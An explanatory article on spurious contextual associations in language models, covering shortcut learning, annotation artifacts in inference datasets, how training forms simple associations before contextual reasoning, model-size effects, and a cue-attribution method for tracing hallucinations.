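# Spurious contextual associations in language models: how one cue can trigger unrelated output

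## What a spurious association is, and how it differs from overfitting

A large language model is a program that continues text using regularities in an enormous body of training text, mostly regularities in which words appear together. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and the model completed it with "school bus driver". The link between the colour and the job is real, because American school buses are yellow, but a man's taste in colours is almost no evidence of what job he does.

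### From a prompt to a completion

GPT-4o is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a raw score, the logit, for every token that could come next, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, so it produced "school bus driver" one token at a time. Because of the exponential, adding to a token's logit multiplies its odds, so a modest increase can make an unlikely token the most likely one. For example, if "yellow" raises the logit of "school" by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, the odds of "school" against any other token rise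 by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

A language model computes the logits from the prompt mainly through two kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward layers. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and "yellow" can affect what follows the final "a" only through attention. A feed-forward layer transforms the information at one position without access to the others, and might turn a mixture of "yellow" and "some job" into higher scores for words about buses. A model stacks many layers of both, and each component adds its output to a running total from which the last step computes the logits. Researchers can therefore study a single component by ablation, which means switching it off, often by setting its output to zero, and seeing what changes.

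The weights, which are the numerical settings of all these components, come from training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a vast collection of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Beeker, in *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, quotes Terra Blevins, who co-wrote the paper with Gonen, as saying that much of what a model learns in pretraining is surface-level. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. Any of these stages can create an association or strengthen an existing one.

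A cue is a word, phrase or sentence form in the prompt that changes what the model writes next. The strength of an association is how much more likely an output becomes when the cue is present, usually measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability with the cue to its probability without it. For example, suppose "school" had a probability of 0.02 with "yellow" in the prompt and 0.001 without it. The ratio would be 20, and its natural logarithm about 3.

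A spurious association is a learned link between a cue and an output that held in the training data but gives no good reason for that output in the case at hand. The same link can therefore be spurious in one prompt and not in another. In the prompt "He drives a yellow vehicle full of children. He works as a", the link between yellow and school buses is a good reason to write "school bus driver", but it would be spurious if the prompt mentioned yellow only as his favorite color.

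A learned association can be too strong for a prompt, as with the man who likes yellow, or absent where it would help. For example, a model may answer a question correctly in its usual wording but get it wrong when the same question is phrased unusually. In both cases, the output depends too much on surface features of the prompt.

### A film-review example

Such failures are usually not overfitting, though people often call them that. Suppose somebody collects film reviews, half positive and half negative, to train a classifier to tell the two apart. One director's name appears in 95% of the positive reviews and only 5% of the negative ones, perhaps because many of the reviews come from a fan site. Here are three rules the classifier might learn.

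Three rules could classify film reviews as positive or negative. The first memorizes the label of every training review and guesses at random on any other review. The second answers "positive" if the director's name appears and "negative" otherwise. The third uses the opinion the reviewer expresses, and we can suppose that sarcasm causes it to misclassify one review in twenty, whatever the source.

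| Rule | Training reviews | Fresh reviews, same source | Reviews where the name is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Director's name | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Expressed opinion | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Only the classifier that stores copies of its training reviews overfits. Overfitting means doing well on the training examples and worse on fresh examples from the same source, and a drop from 100% to 50% is an extreme case. This classifier overfits through memorisation, which means retaining particular training examples. Memorisation is not the same as overfitting, though. It can be desirable, since there is no other way to know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a classifier can also overfit to chance quirks of its training set without storing any whole review.

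The name rule is as accurate on fresh reviews from the training source as on the training reviews themselves, so it isn't overfitting in the textbook sense. It is a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on data from the training source but fails where the correlation behind it is absent. If the name occurs in a share *a* of the positive reviews and a share *b* of the negative ones, the rule's accuracy is ½(1 + *a* − *b*). With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.05, the accuracy is 95%. It would fall to 50% where the name is equally common in both classes, and to 5% on a site where reviewers dislike the director and the two shares are reversed.

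The yellow example most resembles the name rule, but it does not fit neatly into the table because no single job would be correct for the man. The completion does not contain "yellow", so this is also not plain copying, in which words already in the prompt become more likely to reappear.

### Why a held-out test misses the fault

The usual way to check a classifier is to set aside a random part of the data before training and test on that. This held-out test estimates accuracy only on the source the data came from. Since the held-out reviews contain the director's name in the same proportions, the name rule and the opinion rule get the same score, and a larger test set would only establish the 95% more precisely. Their scores separate under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Splitting the held-out reviews by whether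 the name appears would also show that the name rule mislabels every negative review containing it, but only someone who already suspected the name would know to split by it.

Collecting more reviews from the same place does not help either. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show this with a simple model of biased collection. In the source, a word is equally common with either label. With probability *r*, the collector discards a negative example containing the word and draws another. Among the collected examples with the word, the share of positives is then 1/(2 − *r*). This share is one half without bias and 95% when *r* is about 0.947. It does not depend on the size of the dataset, so more data only reduces the random variation around a biased figure.

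D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors with equally good held-out scores. Something as arbitrary as the random seed may determine which one it returns. They distinguish this from a conflict built into the data. Doctors, for instance, had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs relied heavily on the ink. The doctors may have known things that no photograph shows, so the best possible score on that data requires the ink. When a procedure is underspecified, a sound rule would score just as well, but training may not arrive at it. The film reviews are an example, since a rule based on the name and a rule based on the opinion both score 95%. A developer can therefore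 hope to steer an underspecified procedure towards the sound rule without lowering held-out accuracy, whereas giving up the ink would lower it.

### From annotation artefacts to current models

Much of the early evidence in language came from natural language inference, a task in which a system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build large datasets, researchers paid crowd workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for a given premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI (MNLI) correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. It could do this because the workers had fallen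 into habits, such as using "nobody", "never" or "nothing" to contradict a premise and adding a purpose to write something merely possible. The instructions may have encouraged the last habit, since their own example had puppies running "to catch a stick".

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models rely on shortcuts based on sentence structure, such as assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The MNLI training set contained 2,158 examples that fit the rule and only 261 that contradicted it. The paper's test set, HANS, includes thousands of sentence pairs on which this rule or one of two narrower versions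 gives the wrong answer. Four models with high scores on MNLI mostly got less than 10% of those pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. One of the four was BERT, then among the best language models for such tasks.

Results on HANS also show underspecification. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI a hundred times, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All hundred copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object (does "the doctor visited the lawyer" imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"?), they scored anywhere from 0% to 66.2%, and their MNLI scores could not have been used to pick out the copies that did well.

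A year later, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) combined such findings with similar ones from image recognition and provided the classification used in the table above. In its toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, size or location to solve the task. It learned to use location, and its performance fell to random guessing once the shapes were moved.

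Since then, mainly the models have changed. BERT with ordinary training still does poorly, scoring between about 1% and 10% in *UNMASK* (2026) on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail. But most people now use large models that answer from an instruction, without any training on the benchmark's examples. These models' pretraining text may include the benchmark itself, so memorisation has become a serious rival explanation for a good score.

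Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested the two explanations on eight large models. They deleted every noun from the test items, which leaves many of them unanswerable for a human reader, and measured how much of each model's above-chance performance remained. The models that answer directly kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, which has fewer cues because its annotators wrote items to fool strong models. Model size made little difference. To rule out memorisation, the researchers built 368 new items, most of them based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. With nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style (50–75%) than on items without its telltale cues (37–57%). When the researchers deleted function words such as "not" instead, the order reversed in all seven models tested. Memorisation cannot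 explain this pattern, because no model had seen the new items.

The evidence is limited because most of the new items had a single annotator and the items without cues were also longer. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before answering, kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI, which hints that reasoning weakens the effect. But this is one model tested on 400 items per task, and on the new items it leaned the same way as the others. More importantly, every model got 93–98% of the cue-free items right when the nouns were left in, so the large models can draw the inference. They also pick up the cue, and an ordinary test score doesn't show which of the two produced a given answer.

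### The dispute over the word "spurious"

Almost every word carries some information about almost any label, so it is hard to say which correlations should be called spurious. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, that all correlations between single words and labels are spurious in a task that requires understanding language. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature changes the label probabilities by itself. Even "amazing" in a film review should not, on its own, make a positive label more likely, because a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. They grant that relying on the word is useful if the aim is only to sort reviews. Under their statistical test, a very large number of words in SNLI violate the condition, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "near".

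Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups together different kinds of correlation. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" are correlated with a positive verdict. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the verdict positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. He calls a label invariant to a feature if changing only that feature would not change the label. He argues that the correlations worth removing are those in which a word is informative about the label but the label is invariant to the word. In the film reviews, this is true of the director's name but not of "dull".

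He also shows how rarely Gardner's condition could hold. In a miniature language whose sentences consist of a subject, a verb that may be negated and an adjective, each part is uninformative by itself only if three things are true: reviewers praise and criticize each subject equally often, negation is equally common in positive and negative sentences, and exactly half of all sentences contain a negation. Real writing doesn't meet these conditions. Even in this balanced language, adding "not" would still reverse a sentence's sentiment, so a word that is uninformative by itself can still matter a great deal.

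Eisenstein seems right on the narrower point, but his test requires someone to know, before looking at any correlation, what should not affect the label. He accepts that every definition of spuriousness needs this kind of knowledge. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that neither criterion helps with some troublesome features, because the label does depend on them. Negation is a likely example, since a classifier must take account of "not" but makes mistakes when it treats the word as enough to decide the label.

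In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed an initial sample of 65 papers and found very few that used the word in that sense. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not what a human would use, or did social harm. A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not another. For example, the height of the tide does not cause the brightness of the night, since the moon drives both, but it predicts brightness quite reliably.

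For text generation, relevance is the most workable of these standards, and the definition given earlier is based on it. Gonen and colleagues add a baseline, counting an influence as "undue" when the prompt and the output are more closely related in meaning than one would expect in natural text. On either standard, a single completion proves little, since some men who like yellow do drive school buses. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison in Eisenstein's spirit, in which one removes or replaces the colour, leaves the rest of the prompt alone, and checks whether the job changes too.

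## How training turns co-occurrence into an association

Training adjusts a language model's weights by gradient descent. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a batch of text, and each update moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. If a cue usually comes before one particular word, the sentences containing it push the weights the same way. When the right word depends on the rest of the text, different sentences push towards different words, and early in training those pushes mostly cancel out.

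Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied this in a model small enough that the first training step can be worked out by hand. They call a prediction a distributional association if it depends only on the last token, and in-context reasoning if it depends on several tokens, possibly far apart. After "John gave a book to", the last word alone makes "the" a reasonable guess. If the text has mentioned Mary, her name may be a better guess, but a model needs the earlier text to predict it.

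### The noisy recall task

The artificial language has 65 ordinary tokens and one noise token. One ordinary token, *q*, serves as a trigger. For each sequence, the data-generating program draws a correct token at random. After each *q* in that sequence, the next token is the correct token with probability 1 − α and the noise token with probability α. Everywhere else, tokens follow one another with the frequencies of characters in a small sample of Shakespeare. The sequence ends in *q*, and the model has to predict the next token.

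Suppose the trigger is "k" and the noise token is "#". In one sequence, "k" is followed by either "m" or "#", and in another by either "t" or "#". Because the noise token is the same in every sequence, a model can learn that "#" often follows "k", much as it learns that "the" often follows "to". To predict "m" or "t", it has to find an earlier "k" in the same sequence and copy the token that came after it.

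Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer at α = 0.5. The trained model gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, matching the data. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the probability of the correct token rose to about 0.98. So that layer had been supplying the noise, and the rest of the model had learned the context-dependent part almost perfectly. The second layer's attention went to the correct tokens that followed earlier triggers and skipped the noise tokens.

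The model learned to predict the noise token first, giving it a probability close to 1 within about five training steps. This probability later fell to one half as the attention learned to find the correct token.

Where a model stores the association depends on its design. When the researchers removed the first feed-forward layer instead of the second, the model predicted noise more often. When the second feed-forward layer was purely linear, removing the first worked better. In a model without any feed-forward layers, the attention weights had to store the noise association as well. Feed-forward layers therefore only tend to store associations, and the finding about the order of learning is more robust.

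### The first training step, by hand

To see why the noise comes first, take a single linear feed-forward layer whose weights all start at zero. Every logit is then zero, and the softmax gives each of the 66 tokens a probability of 1/66, or about 0.015. For one training sequence, gradient descent changes the logit of token *k* in proportion to

1[*y* = *k*] − *p*(*k*)

Here *y* is the actual next token, *p*(*k*) is the probability the model gave to *k*, and the bracket equals 1 if *y* is *k* and 0 otherwise. One sequence thus pushes its own next token up by 0.985 and every other token down by 0.015. The layer receives only the final token, which is always *q*, so the pushes from all sequences land on the same weights and average out to the following:

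- towards the noise token: 0.5 − 1/66 ≈ 0.485
- towards any one correct token: 0.5/65 − 1/66 ≈ −0.0075

Half of all sequences train the model to predict the noise token. The other half is split among 65 possible correct tokens, so each is the answer in only 1 sequence in 130. The untrained model assigns each of them a higher probability, 1 in 66, so the first training step makes every possible correct token slightly less likely.

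With a learning rate (step size) of 1, the probability of the noise token rises from 0.015 to about 0.025. Later steps keep raising it, because the average push towards the noise token is α minus the token's current probability, which reaches zero only when the two are equal. A feed-forward layer by itself would settle at a probability of 0.5 for the noise token and divide the other half evenly among the 65 ordinary tokens.

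The same matching of rates occurs in a full-sized model. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 whose developers published all the data they used to fine-tune it. In that data, answers to maths problems with two numbered parts contained the phrase "I hope it is correct" 93% of the time, a pattern covering more than 100,000 examples. Tülu 3 often ends its own answers to such problems with the phrase, though nobody meant to teach this habit and the phrase has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the data and trained again, the model never produced it. When they changed the share of examples containing the phrase, its rate in the output changed too.

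### The general result

Chen and colleagues prove a version of the calculation that includes attention. Their simplified model adds the outputs of one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. The theorem assumes that the number of ordinary tokens *N* and the sequence length *T* are large, α is a fixed fraction, the vectors for different tokens are at right angles, and all trainable weights start at zero. Away from the trigger, every ordinary token is equally likely to come next. Training consists of one gradient step on *m* independent sequences, with learning rate η_f for the feed-forward weights and η_v for the attention weights that determine what information the layer passes on.

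Let Δ be the logit of the noise token minus the highest logit of any other token. Then, with probability 1 − δ,

|Δ_ff − η_f α| ≤ η_f · O(√(ln(2(*N*+1)/δ) / *m*))

|Δ_attn − η_v α̂/*N*| ≤ η_v · O(√((1/(*TN*) + 1/*N*²) · ln(2(*N*+1)/δ) / *m*) + ln(2(*N*+1)/δ) / *m*)

The O(·) omits a constant factor, and α̂ is close to α when noise tokens are a small share of the sequence. At equal learning rates, the noise token's lead is therefore about α in the feed-forward layer and α/*N* in the attention layer. For *N* = 65 and α = 0.5, these leads are about 0.5 and 0.0077. The hand calculation gives 0.485 + 0.0075, or about 0.492, for the feed-forward lead. The feed-forward layer also needs far less data. The number of sequences it needs grows only with the logarithm of *N*, while attention needs on the order of *N* sequences before its signal stands out from the random variation between them.

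Attention is also at a disadvantage because the weights that determine which positions it draws on get no gradient in the first step, so it starts by averaging over the whole sequence. A second theorem shows that, once the feed-forward layer has learned the noise, one step with unlimited data makes attention favour positions just after a trigger and, among those, positions that hold ordinary tokens over those that hold noise. The proof relies on the noise token being rarer overall than the other tokens, and Chen and colleagues note that it would give the opposite result if the noise token were more common.

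These theorems concern single steps near the start of training, so they explain why the association forms first but not how long it lasts. The association fits the training data, where noise is the right answer half the time, and is spurious only where the trigger no longer predicts noise.

### "Madrid is located in"

Chen and colleagues looked for the same division of labour in Pythia, a family of language models with hundreds of saved copies from different points in training. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the one-billion-parameter Pythia-1B gave "the" a high probability from about the tenth training step onwards and learned "Spain" later. In a test with 30 prepositions, "the" was also among the top predictions after about ten steps in three sizes of Pythia.

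They then used LASER, a method from Sharma and colleagues in 2023, to weaken the association. LASER breaks a weight matrix down into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size, and keeps only the largest ones. The number of patterns is the rank of the matrix. In Pythia-1B, the researchers kept 1.25% of the rank of one feed-forward matrix in the last layer, with these results:

| Next token | Full model | After LASER |
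|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| "Spain" | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| "a" | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| "southern" | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| "northern" | 0.021 | 0.046 |

The full model continued with "the north of Spain", which is grammatical but wrong, since Madrid is in the centre of the country. After LASER, it wrote "Spain". LASER added no information, so Pythia-1B must already have had what it needed to give that answer, and the discarded weights had been favouring "the". LASER also roughly doubled the probabilities of "southern" and "northern", so it doesn't favour only correct answers. The unmodified model also predicts "Spain" when given the clearer prompt "Madrid is located in the country of".

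How far this carries over to larger models is uncertain. The tests on facts used 20 such prompts and models no larger than Pythia-2.8B, which is small by current standards. The researchers searched for the layer, matrix and rank that worked best for each model and task, so their results cannot be used to locate an association in a new model.

They also tried LASER on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with Phi-3 and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. With one worked example in the prompt, all three models improved, Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% and the two Llamas by 1.0 and 1.4 points. With the usual eight examples, all three got worse by 0.4 to 2.7 points, so the discarded weights evidently held something useful too. The results from these larger models do support the weaker claim that some feed-forward weights can interfere with using the context, at least when the prompt offers little help.

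### When the easy feature is almost enough

In the recall task, the average loss on the final token starts at ln 66, or about 4.19. Learning the noise link alone lowers it to 2.78, but a model that also finds the correct token can reach 0.69. Because of this gap, training keeps adjusting the weights until attention learns to find that token. In the film-review example, however, the director's name alone predicts the correct label for 95% of the training reviews, so a classifier that uses it has little to gain from learning what the reviewers thought.

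Researchers call the preference for easy features simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested an extreme case, in which every feature predicted the label perfectly but one was simpler than the rest. Randomising the simplest feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomising all the complex ones made no difference, so the networks had ignored the complex features. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined the bias rigorously and showed that it occurs in networks with a single hidden layer. The bias can do harm even when there is no shortcut to learn. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model trained on balanced data can still perform worse on one group than another, just because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

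*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) explains how memorisation can keep a network from learning a better feature when an easy one fails on, say, 5% of examples. The paper uses simulated data modelled on a task in which a network has to tell cows from camels, and 90% of the training pictures show a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The background is easier to learn than the animal, but the animal is enough to classify every picture correctly.

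In one version, the pictures had no incidental detail. The network first learned the background, then had to switch to the animal to classify the camels on grass correctly. In the other version, each picture also had its own random details. The network again learned the background first, but it could then use those details to memorise the exceptions one at a time. Its training loss reached zero, so no error remained to make it learn the animal.

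Bayat and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier when each example has many random details and the spurious feature is much quicker to learn. The classifier gets every training example right in both versions. It classifies new examples by the animal if memorisation was impossible, but if memorisation was possible, it still relies on the background, with probability approaching 1. It would then be right on 90% of new pictures from the same source and on 50% where the background is uninformative.

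Bayat and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation harms generalisation when combined with memorisation, but does not always do so by itself. That seems too general, because the real feature in their setup is good enough to make the spurious one unnecessary. This is often not the case, as with the ink marks around skin lesions. For regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and the loss on new data from the same source. Some reliance can lower that loss, so training can favour the spurious feature even if the model memorises nothing.

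Pretraining also allows less memorisation than the cow-and-camel simulation. A language model trained on a huge amount of varied text never gets near zero loss, so there is always some pressure to use the context. Fine-tuning for many passes over a small dataset comes much closer to the theorem's conditions.

### Larger models

If memorising training examples lets a model keep a shortcut, a model that can memorise more might rely on shortcuts more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in image classifiers, in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In one task, models classified celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. Hair colour was correlated with gender in the dataset, and blond men were the smallest group. The error rate on the group each model handled worst was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for networks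 large enough to fit every training photograph, even though the larger networks had a lower average error.

"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" explains why larger networks can do worse on examples that don't fit a spurious correlation. A small network can't memorise these exceptions, so it has to use features that work for every group. A large network can fit the training data in many ways, but training tends to find one that memorises few examples. If nine examples in ten follow the spurious feature and the real feature is noisy, the network can memorise fewer examples by using the spurious feature and memorising the remaining tenth. In the paper's simulations, greater size stopped hurting performance when the groups were equally large or when the spurious feature was not informative enough.

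The networks that got worse with size had been trained with extra weight on the smaller groups, so that each group counted equally. Under ordinary training, the worst-group error was high at every size. Developers do not pretrain language models with this weighting, so the finding does not imply that a larger language model will be worse.

Studies of language models themselves point in both directions. The strongest evidence that size can hurt comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They trained models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on strings of random tokens. Pairs of statements shared most of their tokens but had different answers, and one kind of statement was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The researchers measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, and divided that by how often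 it gave the common answer where it was correct. This ratio *R* grew with the logarithm of model size *S*:

*R*(*S*) = γ ln(*S*/*S*_c)

where γ and *S*_c are constants fitted to the data. The ratio grew in the same way with how many times more common the dominant statement was. A year earlier, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) had found a similar effect of size in fine-tuned models of up to seven billion parameters.

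Such a law cannot hold indefinitely, because a model can't give the common answer more than 100% of the time. The models also trained on at most about 20 million tokens of meaningless text, continuing until they stopped improving. Under these conditions, large models can easily memorise the data and gain little from learning anything general, so the result applies more to fine-tuning on a narrow, lopsided dataset than to pretraining.

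Larger models usually make fewer factual errors overall. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) found that, for a fixed amount of training data, larger models trained for longer made up fewer facts, although adding more data raised the rate. *KGHaluBench* (2026) attributes some false answers to a failure to recognise the subject of the question. The rate of these answers was 54.75% for models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and 11.91% for larger commercial models. However, the commercial models differ in much more than size, and neither paper isolates errors caused by spurious associations. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of spurious correlations directly and reports that they cause confident, consistent errors that persist as models grow.

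Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison, because its developers fine-tuned versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same examples. Murray and colleagues took three accidental patterns in those examples and measured how much each cue changed the output. In one pattern, requests containing "Write a Python function" got code without an introductory sentence. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but all three models had clearly learned them, and the researchers saw no other obvious trend with size.

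*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) reports similarly mixed results. On one instruction-following task, with a spurious pattern in 90% of the training examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored lower than the 3- and 8-billion versions after ordinary fine-tuning (31.4% against 33.8% and 33.4%). It scored slightly higher than both after one kind of preference training, and second to the smallest model after another. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested models that score answers about images. Larger versions were more accurate overall, but all of them did poorly on the hardest shifts to new data.

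Most plausibly, larger models get better at using the context without losing the simple associations. Whether an association then overrides the context depends more on how imbalanced the training data are than on the number of parameters.

### More varied data

More varied data can discourage a shortcut by making it fail more often, but Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) show in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that this depends on what varies. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so a rule that moves the first auxiliary to the front and a rule that moves the main auxiliary both give the right question. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary belongs to the clause about singing. Moving that one produces the ungrammatical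 "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The researchers varied a second set of sentences that the model only had to repeat. All 50 training runs failed to learn the correct rule when none of these sentences had a clause inserted between the subject and its verb, but most runs learned it when all of them did. In both cases, accuracy on new examples from the training source was 100%.

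Next, they kept the inserted clauses and varied the number of distinct sentence structures. With fewer than five, the models memorised the structures and could not apply the rule to new ones. With between 5 and 20, accuracy on the sentences that distinguish the rules rose and fell during training. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the correct rule. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) likewise found that models trained on low-diversity data preferred neither rule, even when the network was deepened to as many as 12 layers.

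But when 99% of the repeated sentences lacked an inserted clause, adding more structures among the remaining 1% made the models settle firmly on the wrong rule. In both cases, variety discouraged memorisation, and the models instead learned whichever rule most of the data favoured. These were tiny models with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to larger ones. Still, adding many new kinds of example may make a model follow a shortcut more consistently if the balance between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that break it stays the same.

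## How one cue outweighs the rest of the prompt

Most prompts contain several cues, which can point to different outputs. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) argue that many hallucinations, or false statements by language models, come from such conflicts. Their main example uses Olmo-7B, a model whose training data are public. The prompt describes a successful singer born in New York and ends with "He is El". Elvis Crespo was born there and would fit, but the model named singers born elsewhere. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made "Elton John" more likely. Elton John wrote songs for that film, but he comes from England, and someone who never watched the film is unlikely to have worked on it.

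### The measure Ψ

A subsequence is what remains of a text after deleting any number of tokens and keeping the rest in order. For example, "The successful singer was born in New York" contains the subsequence "singer … New York" but not "New York … singer". A cue can therefore consist of words scattered across the prompt.

For a cue *c* and an output *o*, both of them subsequences, Sun and colleagues define the association as

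Ψ(*o*, *c*) = ln [ P(*o* in the output | *c* in the prompt) / P(*o* in the output) ]

Ψ is positive if the cue makes the output more likely, negative if the cue makes it less likely, and zero if the cue makes no difference. The denominator is the output's probability across all prompts, with or without the cue. For a rare cue, this is almost the same as the output's probability without the cue, so Ψ is very close to the association strength defined earlier. Linguists have long used the same quantity, called pointwise mutual information, for pairs of words. Researchers can only estimate Ψ from a sample, because the probabilities refer to every prompt people might write.

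Sun and colleagues then prove that, if the cues are independent, their associations add up:

ln P(*o* | prompt) = ln P(*o*) + Σ Ψ(*o*, *c*)

The sum includes every subsequence of the prompt. Most subsequences are almost unrelated to any given output, so a few strong cues usually determine the result.

The following values are invented to show how this works. Suppose the two names are equally common overall and only three cues matter.

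| Cue (invented values of Ψ) | "ton John" | "vis Crespo" |
|---|---|---|
| "successful singer … El" | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| "born in New York" | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total without the film | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| "Lion King" | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Total with the film | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Without the film, Crespo leads by 1.5, for odds of e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1. With it, Elton John leads by 0.5, or about 1.6 to 1. The birthplace counts for as much as before, but the other cues now outweigh it. In Olmo-7B, the wrong singers appeared even without the film, so "successful singer" and "El" must have been enough by themselves.

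### Where the addition breaks down

The proof assumes that cues occur independently of one another, both across all prompts and among the prompts that lead to the output in question. Real text violates both assumptions. Suppose "New" and "York" almost always occur together and each makes some output ten times as likely. They carry the same evidence, but the sum counts it twice and makes the output a hundred times as likely. If the output's overall probability were 2%, the formula would give 200%.

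The assumptions can't hold for the sum as written, because it includes overlapping subsequences. A prompt that contains "New York" necessarily contains "York". Sun and colleagues reply that a transformer can represent different subsequences by nearly perpendicular vectors, so that their associations act independently. But that describes how a model stores cues, while the proof requires cues to be independent in the prompts themselves. The additive model is good at predicting whether a cue makes an output more or less likely, but poor at predicting the final probability.

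Their description of the transformer's last attention layer is more realistic. In it, a candidate token's logit is the sum of the cues' associations with it, each multiplied by a weight that depends on attention. The attention given to all positions in the prompt adds up to a fixed total. An added sentence about The Lion King could therefore raise the logit of "Elton John" both by adding a cue for him and by leaving less attention for the birthplace. Their theorem shows that a transformer can represent subsequences this way, and that the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of their length. The proof sets the transformer's weights by hand, so it doesn't show that training produces the same arrangement.

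They also give a reason why common cues end up stronger. In a simplified model, the training signal for the link between a cue and a next token is at most proportional to

P(cue) × | predicted probability − actual probability |

where both probabilities inside the bars are for the token given the cue, averaged over the training texts. Take a cue that occurs in one text in a thousand and whose predictions are off by 0.5. Its limit is 0.0005, the same as for a cue that occurs in half of all texts and is off by only 0.001. Training can therefore leave large errors on rare cues while it is still making tiny corrections to common ones.

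### Tracing an error back to its cue

If a few cues decide the output, it should be possible to find them. Most attribution methods score each token by its importance within one prompt. Sun and colleagues instead look for the part of the prompt that brings the same error back in many different contexts. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Make about 500 altered copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick tokens at random and replace each one with a random choice from the tokens whose vectors are most similar to its own. "Born" might become "died" or "married", and "before" might become "after".
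2. Run the model on every copy and record whether the error appears.
3. For each single token of the original prompt, estimate Ψ by comparing how often the error appears in copies that kept the token with how often it appears overall. Keep the 20 tokens with the highest values.
4. Extend each of these by one more token from the prompt, estimate Ψ for all the resulting combinations, and again keep the best 20. Repeat until the combinations reach the maximum length or stop improving.

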